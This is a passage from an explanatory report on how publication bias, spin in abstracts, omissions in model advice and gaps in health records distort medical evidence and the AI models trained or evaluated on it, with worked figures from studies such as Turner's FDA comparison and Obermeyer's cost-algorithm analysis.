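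To measure publication bias, researchers need a list of trials that doesn't come from the journals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one, because a company that wants approval for a medicine must give it the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives each trial's plan before the trial starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or replace its main outcome with one that had a better result.

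### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

Erick Turner and his co-workers used FDA reviews to check the journals in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The reviews covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients:

| In the journals | Trials the FDA judged positive | Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable |
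|---|---|---|
| Article agreed with the FDA | 37 | 3 |
| Article made the trial look positive | – | 11 |
| No article | 1 | 22 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive in print. The FDA had judged only 37 of the 51 (73%) positive. Leaving trials unpublished therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles raised it to 94%. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or editors had rejected them.

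The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The usual measure is the *effect size*, the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41, or 32% higher, in the journals. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on a drug did better than 62% of placebo patients in the FDA's data and 66% in the journals. A model that repeated the journals' figures would correctly report that the drugs beat placebo on average but would overstate the difference.

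Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, the FDA judged 15 positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, journals reported seven as negative and two as positive, and six were never published. Journals had reported only roughly one in ten of the older negative trials as negative. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a difference of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The researchers found no reporting bias in the trials of the two newest drugs.

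The two negative trials that were published as a success both tested desvenlafaxine. Their article pooled the two trials, but pooling alone would not have produced a significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures, they found an effect of 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28). The article also changed the planned method for handling patients who had dropped out, and with that change the pooled result became significant. The abstract reported this pooled result. The separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section, so they would be missing from the training data of a model trained only on the abstract.

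New rules may have contributed to the improvement. In the mid-2000s, major journals began to require advance registration of trials, and a 2007 US law required public registration and reporting. But the comparison covers only the benefits of one class of drugs. It also leaves out drugs that were never approved, whose trials companies probably have even less reason to publish.

### Unreported trials and single cases

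US rules require many sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of completing a trial. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of trials that very probably fall under this requirement, and whose results were due, had posted none. On 30 March 2026, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. Formal action is much rarer. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the most recent noncompliance letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

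The FDA blames companies for suppressing unfavourable results, but the 29.6% includes all trials with missing results, favourable or not, and some of those results may have appeared in a journal. The harm depends on which results are missing. Suppose half of 100 trials are positive and 30 have no results. If those 30 are a random sample, about half of the trials with results are still positive. If all 30 are negative, 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%, are positive.

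Other recent evidence is mixed. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. From 2017, approvals most often rested on a single study, so a new drug often has no second trial that could contradict a flattering article about the first. But Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, reports that companies completed the studies the FDA had requested at approval for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned, and made the vast majority of the results public. Companies may be more careful with studies that the regulator is waiting for.

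No such rules apply to a doctor who tries a drug on one patient and writes a case report. Suppose 40 doctors each try a drug on one patient for an unapproved use, and 4 patients recover, all of whom would have recovered without it. If 2 of those 4 doctors publish the case and only 1 of the other 36 does, two thirds of the published cases are successes, although nine in ten patients got no better. Journals also like reports of unexpected harm, so the bias doesn't always favour the drug. Cases in which the patient took the drug and nothing happened are probably the least likely to be published.

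### Favourable wording in abstracts

A published negative trial can still leave a positive impression through *spin*, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding of spin in about 60% of abstracts from trials with no significant main result. It also cites an estimate that clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read a paper's abstract as the full paper. A model's training text may also be skewed towards abstracts, because many full papers are behind paywalls.

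Yun and colleagues tested whether spin affects language models. They used 30 abstracts from cancer trials, each of which praised the treatment even though the trial had found no significant difference in any main outcome. Researchers in an earlier project had rewritten each abstract without spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length and replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A". In one pair, the original calls treatment A "at least as effective as" its comparator, while the rewritten version calls it "not more effective". Both give the same result for the main outcome, with a p-value of 0.43.

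Each of 22 models read both versions and rated the treatment's benefit to patients from 0 to 10. On average, the models rated the spun version 3.38 points higher. Clinicians and cancer researchers who answered the same question in the earlier project rated it 0.71 points higher. Every model had a larger gap than the experts, including the models that were good at detecting spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time.

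The average gap fell considerably, to 1.14, when the prompt told a model to look for spin and then rate the treatment. It fell less, to 1.94, when the prompt told the model whether the abstract contained spin. This suggests that the models had much of the ability they needed but didn't use it unprompted.

The rewritten abstracts differ from the originals in content as well as tone, so the ideal gap is not zero. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract adds the death rates and drops a secondary result that favoured treatment A, so a careful reader might reasonably rate the two versions differently. Models may also use more of the ten-point scale than cautious experts do, which would widen their gap without any difference in judgement. In a second test, on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, the gap was smaller, at 1.99, though GPT-4o had written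 the neutral versions and may have left some spin in. The newest models in the study, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old.

The 22 models also rewrote the cancer abstracts for a reader about ten years old. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and the gaps between spun and neutral versions ranged from 2.47 to 4.32 points, close to the gaps for the original abstracts. So simplifying the abstracts didn't remove the favourable impression, at least for other models. No patients read the summaries, and the experiment couldn't show whether simplifying made the spin stronger.

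These experiments test how a model reads an abstract it is given, not what it learned in training. A model is trained to predict the authors' actual words, including the flattering ones. If it saw only the journal articles on the older antidepressants, it would learn that 94% of the trials succeeded, just as a risk predictor learns the recorded rate of a disease. But a large model's training text probably also includes FDA reviews, critical commentaries and Turner's own papers.

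A more direct test would be to ask models for each drug's effect size and compare the answers with both sets of figures. Mirtazapine would be a good choice because its effect size was 0.22 higher in the journals than in the FDA's data. A model could still pass by repeating Turner's findings, so the test would also need drugs whose unpublished trials nobody has written about.

### Side effects that models leave out

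To find toxicities in a patient's notes, a model works from the text it is given, but to list a treatment's possible side effects, it depends on what it can recall. *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (Seah, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 21 synthetic profiles of women treated with radiotherapy for breast cancer. A team that included more than seven breast radiation oncologists turned consent forms from two academic medical centres into a reference list of correct answers, sorted by how often each side effect occurs.

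*Recall* is another name for sensitivity, here the share of the correct side effects that a model listed. Five of the seven models scored as follows:

| Model | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 82% | 83% | 57% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 79% | 70% | 48% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 63% | 53% | 41% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 75% | 37% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 32% | 21% | 20% |

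These figures are averages over four kinds of prompt, two of which gave the model the experts' list of possible effects to choose from, so they don't measure unaided memory. When GPT-5.3 had to produce its own list with no limit on length, its overall recall was 60%. When it was given the experts' list, recall rose to 87%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 79% to 90%.

That improvement doesn't prove that the models knew the missing effects all along. The experts' list has 31 entries, and 20 to 30 of them are correct for a typical profile. A program that ticked every box would therefore have a recall of 100%, and between 65% and 97% of its answers would be correct. Supplying such a list is still sensible in a clinic, because it prevents a model from inventing effects. Several models had listed bladder inflammation, which can follow pelvic radiotherapy, for women whose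 breasts had been treated.

Brevity doesn't fully explain the omissions either. In another prompt, Seah and colleagues told the models to produce 20 to 30 side effects without the list. GPT-5.3's recall stayed about the same, at 58%, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 79% to 58%. If 25 side effects were correct for a woman, the model would go from listing about 19 to listing about 25, with about 15 correct both times.

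The training text may explain some of the poor recall of rare effects, since these presumably appear in fewer documents and small models have less capacity to retain what appears rarely. The steep declines for Phi-3 and Gemma fit this explanation. GPT-5.3 and o4-mini fit it less well, because both recalled extremely rare effects better than rare ones. How often an effect occurs in patients may differ greatly from how often people write about it. For example, a cancer caused by radiotherapy could be written about more than a common skin change.

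The study didn't examine any training data, so it can't settle the question. Researchers could take a model whose training text is public, count how often the text mentions each side effect in connection with breast radiotherapy, and check whether that count predicts recall better than the effect's frequency in patients does. They could then add documents about the neglected effects, retrain the model and see whether recall improves. The study is also limited by its small number of profiles and its use of consent forms as the standard, since an effect that neither hospital lists would count as a wrong answer.

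### Advice that leaves out a necessary step

Most errors are also omissions when models advise on what to do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three doctors rated possible actions from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed), for a total of 4,249 actions. A model commits an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less.

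Advice from 20 language models and 4 medical search tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no action. These figures measure only potential harm, since no patient received the advice.

The scoring probably exaggerates omissions in one way and misses them in another. The grading software was strict, and often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. But eight language models had proposed the actions for the doctors to rate, so a necessary step that none of them proposed might not be on the list, and a model that left it out would lose no points.

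The search tools, which look up articles and guidelines before they answer, had the lowest rates of potential severe harm, so access to published medicine evidently helped despite any biases in it. But the specialists who set the standard presumably rely on much of the same literature, so the test would not reveal any bias they share with it.

Doctors also omit things that a model has suggested to them. Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write plans for six cases each, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors did better with AI, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both what they actually wrote and the model's own answers.

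Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, looked at whether omissions vary with the stage of care. They gave 30 models the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, and showed each model only what doctors had known at the time. Overall, 29 of the 30 models left out required items more often than they got them wrong. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was nearly even, at 7.1% and 7.4%. For clinical decisions alone, the models together produced this pattern:

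| Stage of care | Decisions left out | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before diagnosis and treatment | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Toxicity | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Part of this pattern comes from the form of the question. A model asked for a cancer's stage has to name one, so its failures are wrong answers, but a model asked which tests a patient needs can stop after the obvious ones. Typical omissions were hepatitis B screening and baseline hearing and dental checks, which prepare a patient for treatment. A reviewer who checks only whether the listed tests are correct can easily overlook these omissions.

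Zhang and colleagues also varied the request while keeping the patient's file and the marking scheme the same. With an open-ended request, decision quality fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. With a detailed checklist, it rose by a median of 2.2 points, but 28 models also made more claims that the file didn't support. In one case, the answer to the checklist request presented an unconfirmed inflamed oesophagus as fact and advised interrupting radiotherapy.

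The same models supplied more of the required steps when the request mentioned them, so gaps in their knowledge can't explain all the omissions. Models also seem to have trouble working out what a complete answer should cover. The study can't show whether this comes from published text, which seldom spells out routine steps, or from later training that rewarded short answers.

### Training on outcomes instead of text

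If published text is such a partial source, developers could train models on what happened to treated patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue for this in their position paper *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, noting that doctors spend years in residency watching how patients respond to treatment. Among the general medical models they surveyed, only those trained solely on health records had data that paired treatments with later outcomes.

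Evaluations have the same gap. Kaul and Khurshid reviewed 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 nominally concerned treatment. About 89% of these used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment that used real outcomes.

Agreement with doctors can be very weak evidence of accuracy. In one part of HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether each of 5,105 answers was factually correct. All three agreed on 3,380 of them, or 66.2%. GPT-4.1's accuracy would be 66.2% if it was right about only those answers, and 100% if it was right about all 5,105. The data fit both possibilities equally well because nobody had checked the answers against anything except opinion.

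Clinicians who write marking schemes may also draw on documents more than on their own practice. In a later version of the test, Kaul and Khurshid could trace about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or a similar text. Doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of their departures from guidelines are errors, but some probably reflect judgement that no guideline contains.

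One of their examples is an 87-year-old woman whose heart drug, diltiazem, had made her ankles swell. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and the furosemide made her low potassium worse. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, with good results. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that draws on guidelines, recommended more furosemide. Guidelines tend to list what to add for each condition, and cover symptoms caused by an earlier prescription less.

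A woman with repeated pancreatitis recovered on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that regulators had not approved for her condition. When Gemini checked a test question about her against the drug's official label, it accepted "ineffective" as the right answer. Given the published case report, it switched to "effective, with low certainty", which Kaul and Khurshid consider correct. It still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so it wasn't simply endorsing the drug because the report was favorable. But the "effective" answer rests heavily on one published recovery, and doctors whose patients didn't improve on ivacaftor had less reason to write to a journal.

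The best reply to their argument is that health records suffer from confounding by indication, so a model trained on them could repeat the mistake about asthma and pneumonia deaths. Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign treatment at random, and guidelines at least draw on such trials. Training models on records instead of papers would therefore replace publication bias with an error that can be far larger than the 0.05 to 0.10 exaggeration in the antidepressant literature.

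Kaul and Khurshid have a partial answer. They would train models mainly on records but test them on predicting the results of randomised trials, so a model that had mistaken the doctors' choices for the drug's effect should fail. They want a gradual shift towards records, not a ban on published text. The plan can't check treatments that no trial has tested, however. For the test, one option they suggest is to take only the numbers from published papers and ignore the authors' interpretation, which would remove the spin but not bring back the missing trials. For the older antidepressants, a model that correctly estimated an effect of 0.31 would score worse on a test built from journals than a model that estimated 0.41.

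## Why underrepresented patients bear more of the error

If developers train models on health records instead of papers, it matters more whose illnesses the records contain. A group of patients can be underrepresented because it is small, because doctors test its members less often, because its records are spread across several hospitals, or because the developer chose an outcome that measures its needs badly. The cause matters because more data can help a small group but harm one whose illnesses go unrecorded.

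### Too few patients

A model needs examples to learn what a disease looks like in a particular group. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes skin-cancer models trained mostly on images of light-skinned patients in the United States, Europe and Australia. The models do worse on darker skin, where melanoma is rarer and looks different. It also reports that more than half of published clinical AI models use data from the United States or China, so patients in most other countries may have contributed few examples or none.

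Cross and colleagues cite a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Its sensitivity was as low as 25%, which they attribute to the unequal representation of racial groups. But most intensive-care patients survive, and having few deaths to learn from can also lower a model's sensitivity, so the figure doesn't show how much unequal representation contributed.

Models don't always perform worse for groups with fewer cases. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 97,403 patients at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. Among them, 3,056 White, 468 Hispanic, 376 East Asian and 350 Black patients had codes for Alzheimer's disease. Two ordinary models trained on such codes found between 39% and 53% of probable cases, depending on the model and the ethnic group. They found 45% among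 White patients, in the middle of that range, although White patients had six to nine times as many coded cases as each of the other groups.

Small numbers also make a gap hard to detect. If a developer kept a fifth of these cases for testing, the test set would have 611 White and 70 Black patients with a code. At a sensitivity of 45%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 percentage points either way for White patients and 12 for Black patients, so the developer could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. Including more Black patients would help with both training and testing, provided their labels were correct.

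### Equal risk, unequal recording

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 people in each are ill, so the true risk is 10% in both. The capture rate is 60% in the first group and 30% in the second, and no healthy patient gets the code. The recorded risk is then 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% in the first group and 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% in the second, and a model that can tell the groups apart will learn those figures. If the hospital sets its alert at 5%, the model flags everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

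As in the earlier example with one group, the model looks perfectly calibrated against held-out records, this time for both groups. Comparing sensitivity would reveal a difference, because the model flags all 60 recorded cases in the first group and none of the 30 in the second. But the developer could reply that the second group is healthier, and the records would contain no evidence against this.

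Deleting ethnicity from the features changes little if the model can still infer it from insurance, postcode or past clinic visits. If the model can't infer it, all 2,000 patients get a risk of 4.5% and none are flagged. The gap between the groups disappears, but the hospital now misses 200 ill patients instead of 100.

More records of the same kind would again only bring the model closer to the wrong figures, and can even do harm. Suppose the second group makes up a tenth of all patients, and the developer has too few of their records for the model to treat them separately. The model then estimates 5.7% for everyone, and the alert reaches both groups. With enough records to distinguish the second group, the model lowers their estimate to 3% and stops flagging them.

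The UCLA data show what unequal capture might look like in practice. Tran and colleagues compared the share of patients with an Alzheimer's code with the prevalence expected from long-term studies, which assess people in person. They also counted patients who had no code but did have other diagnoses or medicines that suggest the disease. Dividing the coded share by each of these standards gives two estimates of the capture rate:

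| Group | Coded | Expected from long-term studies | Capture rate | Coded or probable at UCLA | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10.0% | 43% | 18.7% | 23% |
| Black | 5.8% | 18.6% | 31% | 21.5% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 4.3% | 14.0% | 31% | 18.3% | 23% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 53% | 19.4% | 20% |

By the first standard, UCLA captures a much smaller share of cases in Black and Hispanic patients than in White patients. By the second, the capture rates are nearly equal, and highest in Black patients. The first standard is sound only if UCLA's patients are as likely to have Alzheimer's as the people in the long-term studies, and they may not be. The second relies on diagnoses and prescriptions from the same record. If doctors are less likely to investigate memory loss in a Black patient, the record will lack both the Alzheimer's code and the signs of a probable case.

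National figures support the first standard. Tran and colleagues report that Black Americans are almost twice as likely as White Americans to have Alzheimer's, but only 34% more likely to have a diagnosis in Medicare claims. Hispanic Americans are about 50% more likely than White Americans to have the disease, but 18% more likely to have a diagnosis.

The researchers also trained a model that treats patients without a code as unknown instead of healthy, and adjusts for ethnic group. It found 77% to 81% of probable cases in each of the four groups. But the probable cases came from the record, so the result leaves out patients whose symptoms nobody wrote down. As an independent check, the researchers compared genetic risk for Alzheimer's and found it was higher in patients the model flagged than in those it didn't, but they report this only for White, Hispanic and East Asian patients. The evidence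 for the model is therefore weakest for Black patients, the group with the highest expected prevalence.

### Who gets tested

One cause of unequal capture is unequal testing. Chang and colleagues (2022) call a difference in testing rates between groups *disparate censorship*. It leaves outcomes unknown more often in one group than in another. The difference can be appropriate, because a healthier group should need fewer tests. They reserve *undertesting* for cases where one group is tested less than another at the same risk.

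The paper works out when undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately, assuming the developer counts untested patients as negative. If both groups have the same mix of features, and those features indicate the same risk in both, there is no gap in accuracy because the model can't tell the groups apart. If one group has more high-risk patients, the effect depends on which group doctors undertest. In a simulation with ten features, undertesting the lower-risk group produced an AUROC gap of at most 0.01. Undertesting the higher-risk group produced a gap that grew as testing fell, because that group has most of the cases and so more of its cases are mislabeled as negative.

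The features can also mean different things in the two groups. For example, women having a heart attack may have different symptoms from men. A gap is then likely unless doctors test patients within each group in order of their true risk. A doctor who looks for chest pain in everyone would rank women whose main symptom is tiredness too low.

These results concern only ranking, not whether one group's estimates are too low. The simulation was also unusually clean because the features determined exactly who was ill.

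In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) studied laboratory testing in 878,134 emergency visits at one hospital in Boston and one in Michigan. In the raw Boston data, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the White patients were typically nine years older, and nurses had judged their cases more urgent on arrival. The researchers therefore paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit that matched it exactly on age, sex, main complaint and urgency.

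In Boston, the difference in how often white and Black patients had blood counts fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients still had more metabolic panels (63.2% of visits against 61.7%) and blood cultures (10.3% against 9.5%), but Black patients had more troponin tests (19.3% against 17.2%). The Michigan results were similar. The nurses' urgency scores might be biased, but leaving them out of the matching made little difference.

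These differences are far smaller than the gap between 60% and 30%. If infection were equally common in both groups and each culture were equally likely to detect it, Black patients in Boston would have about 8% fewer recorded infections, so a true risk of 3% would appear as 2.8%. For heart attacks, the error could be in the opposite direction, since Black patients had about 12% more troponin tests.

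The study may underestimate the problem, because only about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston had an exact match. It also leaves out anyone who stayed at home or couldn't get to the hospital. It can't show which group had the right number of tests, or how the differences affect a model, because nobody knows which untested patients were ill.

### Care split between institutions

A patient who sees one doctor for her heart and another for her diabetes may have two incomplete files. Cross and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency department that uses a model to give beds first to high-risk patients. If a patient's heart failure is recorded only at another hospital, the model treats her as if she didn't have it and gives her lower priority.

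*Record continuity* is how much of a patient's care one system's files contain. In *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured it in a research network based mainly in Florida by checking what share of the visits in a patient's insurance claims also appeared in the health record. They called continuity high if the record contained at least 20% of the visits, averaged over hospital stays and outpatient care. Only a quarter of the 24,043 patients with type 2 diabetes reached this level.

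The researchers then trained models to predict a first diagnosis of diabetes. A model trained on patients with high continuity had an AUROC of 0.90 on similar patients and 0.57 on those with low continuity, barely better than guessing. A model trained on low-continuity patients scored 0.80 on similar patients and 0.60 on high-continuity ones. A model trained on everyone scored 0.86 on the high-continuity patients and 0.79 on the rest. A developer who keeps only well-documented patients can therefore report a high AUROC for a model that performs poorly on most of the people it will be used on.

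In Florida, Hispanic and Black patients with diabetes had less scattered records than White patients. Continuity was high for 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Black patients, but only 20% of White patients. We might expect the opposite, since Cross and colleagues report that poorer patients are more likely to get care at several institutions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the network includes claims from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. That explains part of the difference at most, because among Medicaid patients alone the figures were still 50% for Hispanic, 42% for Black and 33% for White patients.

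By contrast, in the study of record filters described earlier, Acitores Cortina and colleagues found that requiring fuller records affected Black patients the most in three of four datasets. The group with the most complete records seems to depend on the health system and on who pays, so a developer has to measure completeness for each group.

Huang and colleagues also found that the definition of diabetes can create or remove a gap between ethnic groups. This table gives the share of people without diabetes whom the model wrongly flagged, when trained and tested on everyone:

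| How the study defined diabetes | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes alone | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| A code and a diabetes prescription | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| A code and a high blood sugar test | 6% | 5% | 1% |

The paper states that false alarms were consistently more common among Black and Hispanic patients, but in this comparison that is true only when codes alone define the disease. Some of the false alarms may also be correct, because the people counted as "without diabetes" were those with no diabetes code, and some of them could have had the disease without knowing it.

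These figures may be unreliable because the paper is an unfinished preprint. Its study dates are still blank, and it reports a median continuity of 34.4% although it also puts three quarters of the patients with diabetes below 20%.

### Filling in missing values

Developers often replace a missing test result with an average, either of all patients or of the patient's own group. Using the group average can make the data worse for the people it is meant to help, even though it seems fairer because it allows for differences between groups.

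Suppose doctors mostly weigh patients who look heavy. In one group the recorded weights average 90 kg, and across all patients they average 80 kg. If the group's unweighed members really average 75 kg, the general average is 5 kg too high for them and the group average is 15 kg too high. In general, if an analyst fills every gap with the value m, the average squared error is

(m − μ)² + σ²,

where μ is the true average of the missing values and σ² is their variance. The choice of m affects only the first term, which here is 25 for the general average and 225 for the group average. If the unweighed members actually averaged 88 kg, the group average would be the better choice, with 4 against 64. The recorded data would be identical in both cases.

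Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, prove this for any pair of groups and then test it on 36,296 intensive-care patients. Their model used 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict death within the following week. They chose death because it is less open to misdiagnosis than most outcomes, so label errors should not distort the comparison.

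The two methods were about equally accurate overall, with an AUROC of 0.745 for the general average and 0.744 for the group average. The researchers then imagined a hospital giving priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest estimated risk, and counted deaths among the remaining patients as missed. The model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients when it used the general average, but a larger share when it used the group average. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have had no reason to choose one method over the other. However, the test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the number of Black patients who died was probably small and the size of the gap is uncertain.

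The group average can be the right choice. In one of the paper's simulations, it left the smallest gap when a minority of 1,000 people in a population of 101,000 had less access to a test and the missing results were otherwise random. Switching between the two averages changed the minority's AUROC by more than 0.1 but hardly affected the overall AUROC, because the minority was only 1% of the population.

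Another common method adds a feature marking which values were missing, so the model can use the information in doctors' testing decisions. In the intensive-care data, this raised the overall AUROC from about 0.73 to 0.79. But it widened the AUROC gap between women and men, and between publicly and privately insured patients. For ethnicity, it gave the smallest gap of any method the researchers tried. They found that women, Black patients and publicly insured patients each had about half a test order fewer on the first day than other patients, who averaged around six. The reasons may differ between these groups, which could explain why no single method was best for all of them.

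### Cost as a stand-in for need

Even with complete records, a model can go wrong if the developer chooses the wrong outcome to predict. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to select the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and later outcomes for one widely used product. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the next year, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

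The full paper, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, covers 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar control than White patients with the same score.

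The score predicted cost fairly accurately for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. The error arose because cost reflected illness differently in the two groups. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport and work, along with discrimination and distrust of doctors. The software didn't use race as a feature, so removing it could not have helped.

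The researchers estimated that the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if the hospital replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until those at the threshold were equally ill. No model could do quite this, because the calculation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which nobody knows in advance. A more practical experiment trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the outcome:

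| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs from the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness nearly doubled the share who were Black, though the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's costs. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or improve health. The measure of illness counts chronic conditions recorded in diagnosis codes. If doctors diagnose fewer of Black patients' illnesses, the model will still underestimate their needs, though perhaps by less.

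Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, which makes the software, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. At this hospital, doctors decided whether to enrol patients below the automatic threshold, but their extra information made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

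Some later work has tried to find such errors before a model is in use. Milliman (2020), which sells its own risk models, tested them for the same bias on Medicare data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) revisits the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the outcome to predict, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased one. A hospital could check that many patients before buying or building a model, but the method can only compare the outcomes someone thinks to include.

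Medicare pays private insurers using risk scores that are also based on expected cost. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) describes research that found a revised formula could reduce disparities between ethnic groups without disrupting the system. This finding doesn't show that Medicare has adopted the formula.

### The testing feedback loop

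The loop that Chang and colleagues describe, in which a low score leads to fewer tests and so fewer recorded cases, could widen a gap each time someone retrains the model. Suppose that, in the same two groups with a true risk of 10%, an alert raises the capture rate to 80%, while the lack of one reassures doctors and lowers the rate by a fifth. The first model estimates risks of 6% and 3%. With the alert set at 5%, the next year's records contain 80 cases in the first group and 24 in the second, so the retrained model estimates 8% and 2.4%. A year later the estimates are 8% and 1.9%. The first group now appears to have more than four times the risk of the second, although the true risk in both is still 10%.

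The result depends heavily on how doctors respond. If they ignored the lack of an alert, the second group would stay at 3%, and the gap would grow only because the first group's cases were better recorded. The loop can also correct itself. A patient whose illness doctors miss may get worse and return with obvious symptoms, and the case is then recorded. This is less likely if the disease kills quickly or the patient goes to another hospital.

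Chang and colleagues describe this loop in a diagram and argue for it, but they didn't observe or simulate it. Their simulation shows how undertesting creates a gap in a single round of training. Observing the loop would require a model in use. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on bias in models built from health records. They found 20 suitable studies, and none of the models was in use in real care. Obermeyer and colleagues did study software in use, but they compared patients with similar scores and didn't measure whether a low score led to fewer tests.

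A hospital could look for the first half of the loop in its own data. Patients just below an alert threshold are nearly as ill as those just above it. If doctors tested both groups equally often before the hospital switched on the alert, then began testing those below the threshold less often, the low score probably changed their decisions. To find out whether doctors missed illness as a result, the hospital would need an outcome that doesn't depend on testing, such as deaths from a national register, and enough patients in each ethnic group to compare them.

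## Ways to recover or allow for what was not recorded

Every remedy for missing labels relies on information or assumptions from outside the medical record. For example, a national death register can show which untested patients died, because it covers them too. Making an assumption about the untested patients costs the least. Collecting new data costs more and running a trial usually costs the most, but either can show that an assumption was wrong.

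### Weighting by the chance of a test

To apply the weights described earlier, an analyst first estimates each patient's chance of having the test, using a model based on age, symptoms and whatever else is in the file. She then trains the risk model on the tested patients, with the weights applied. The weighted patients will represent everyone only if the file contains every factor that affected both testing and illness, and if some patients of every kind were tested.

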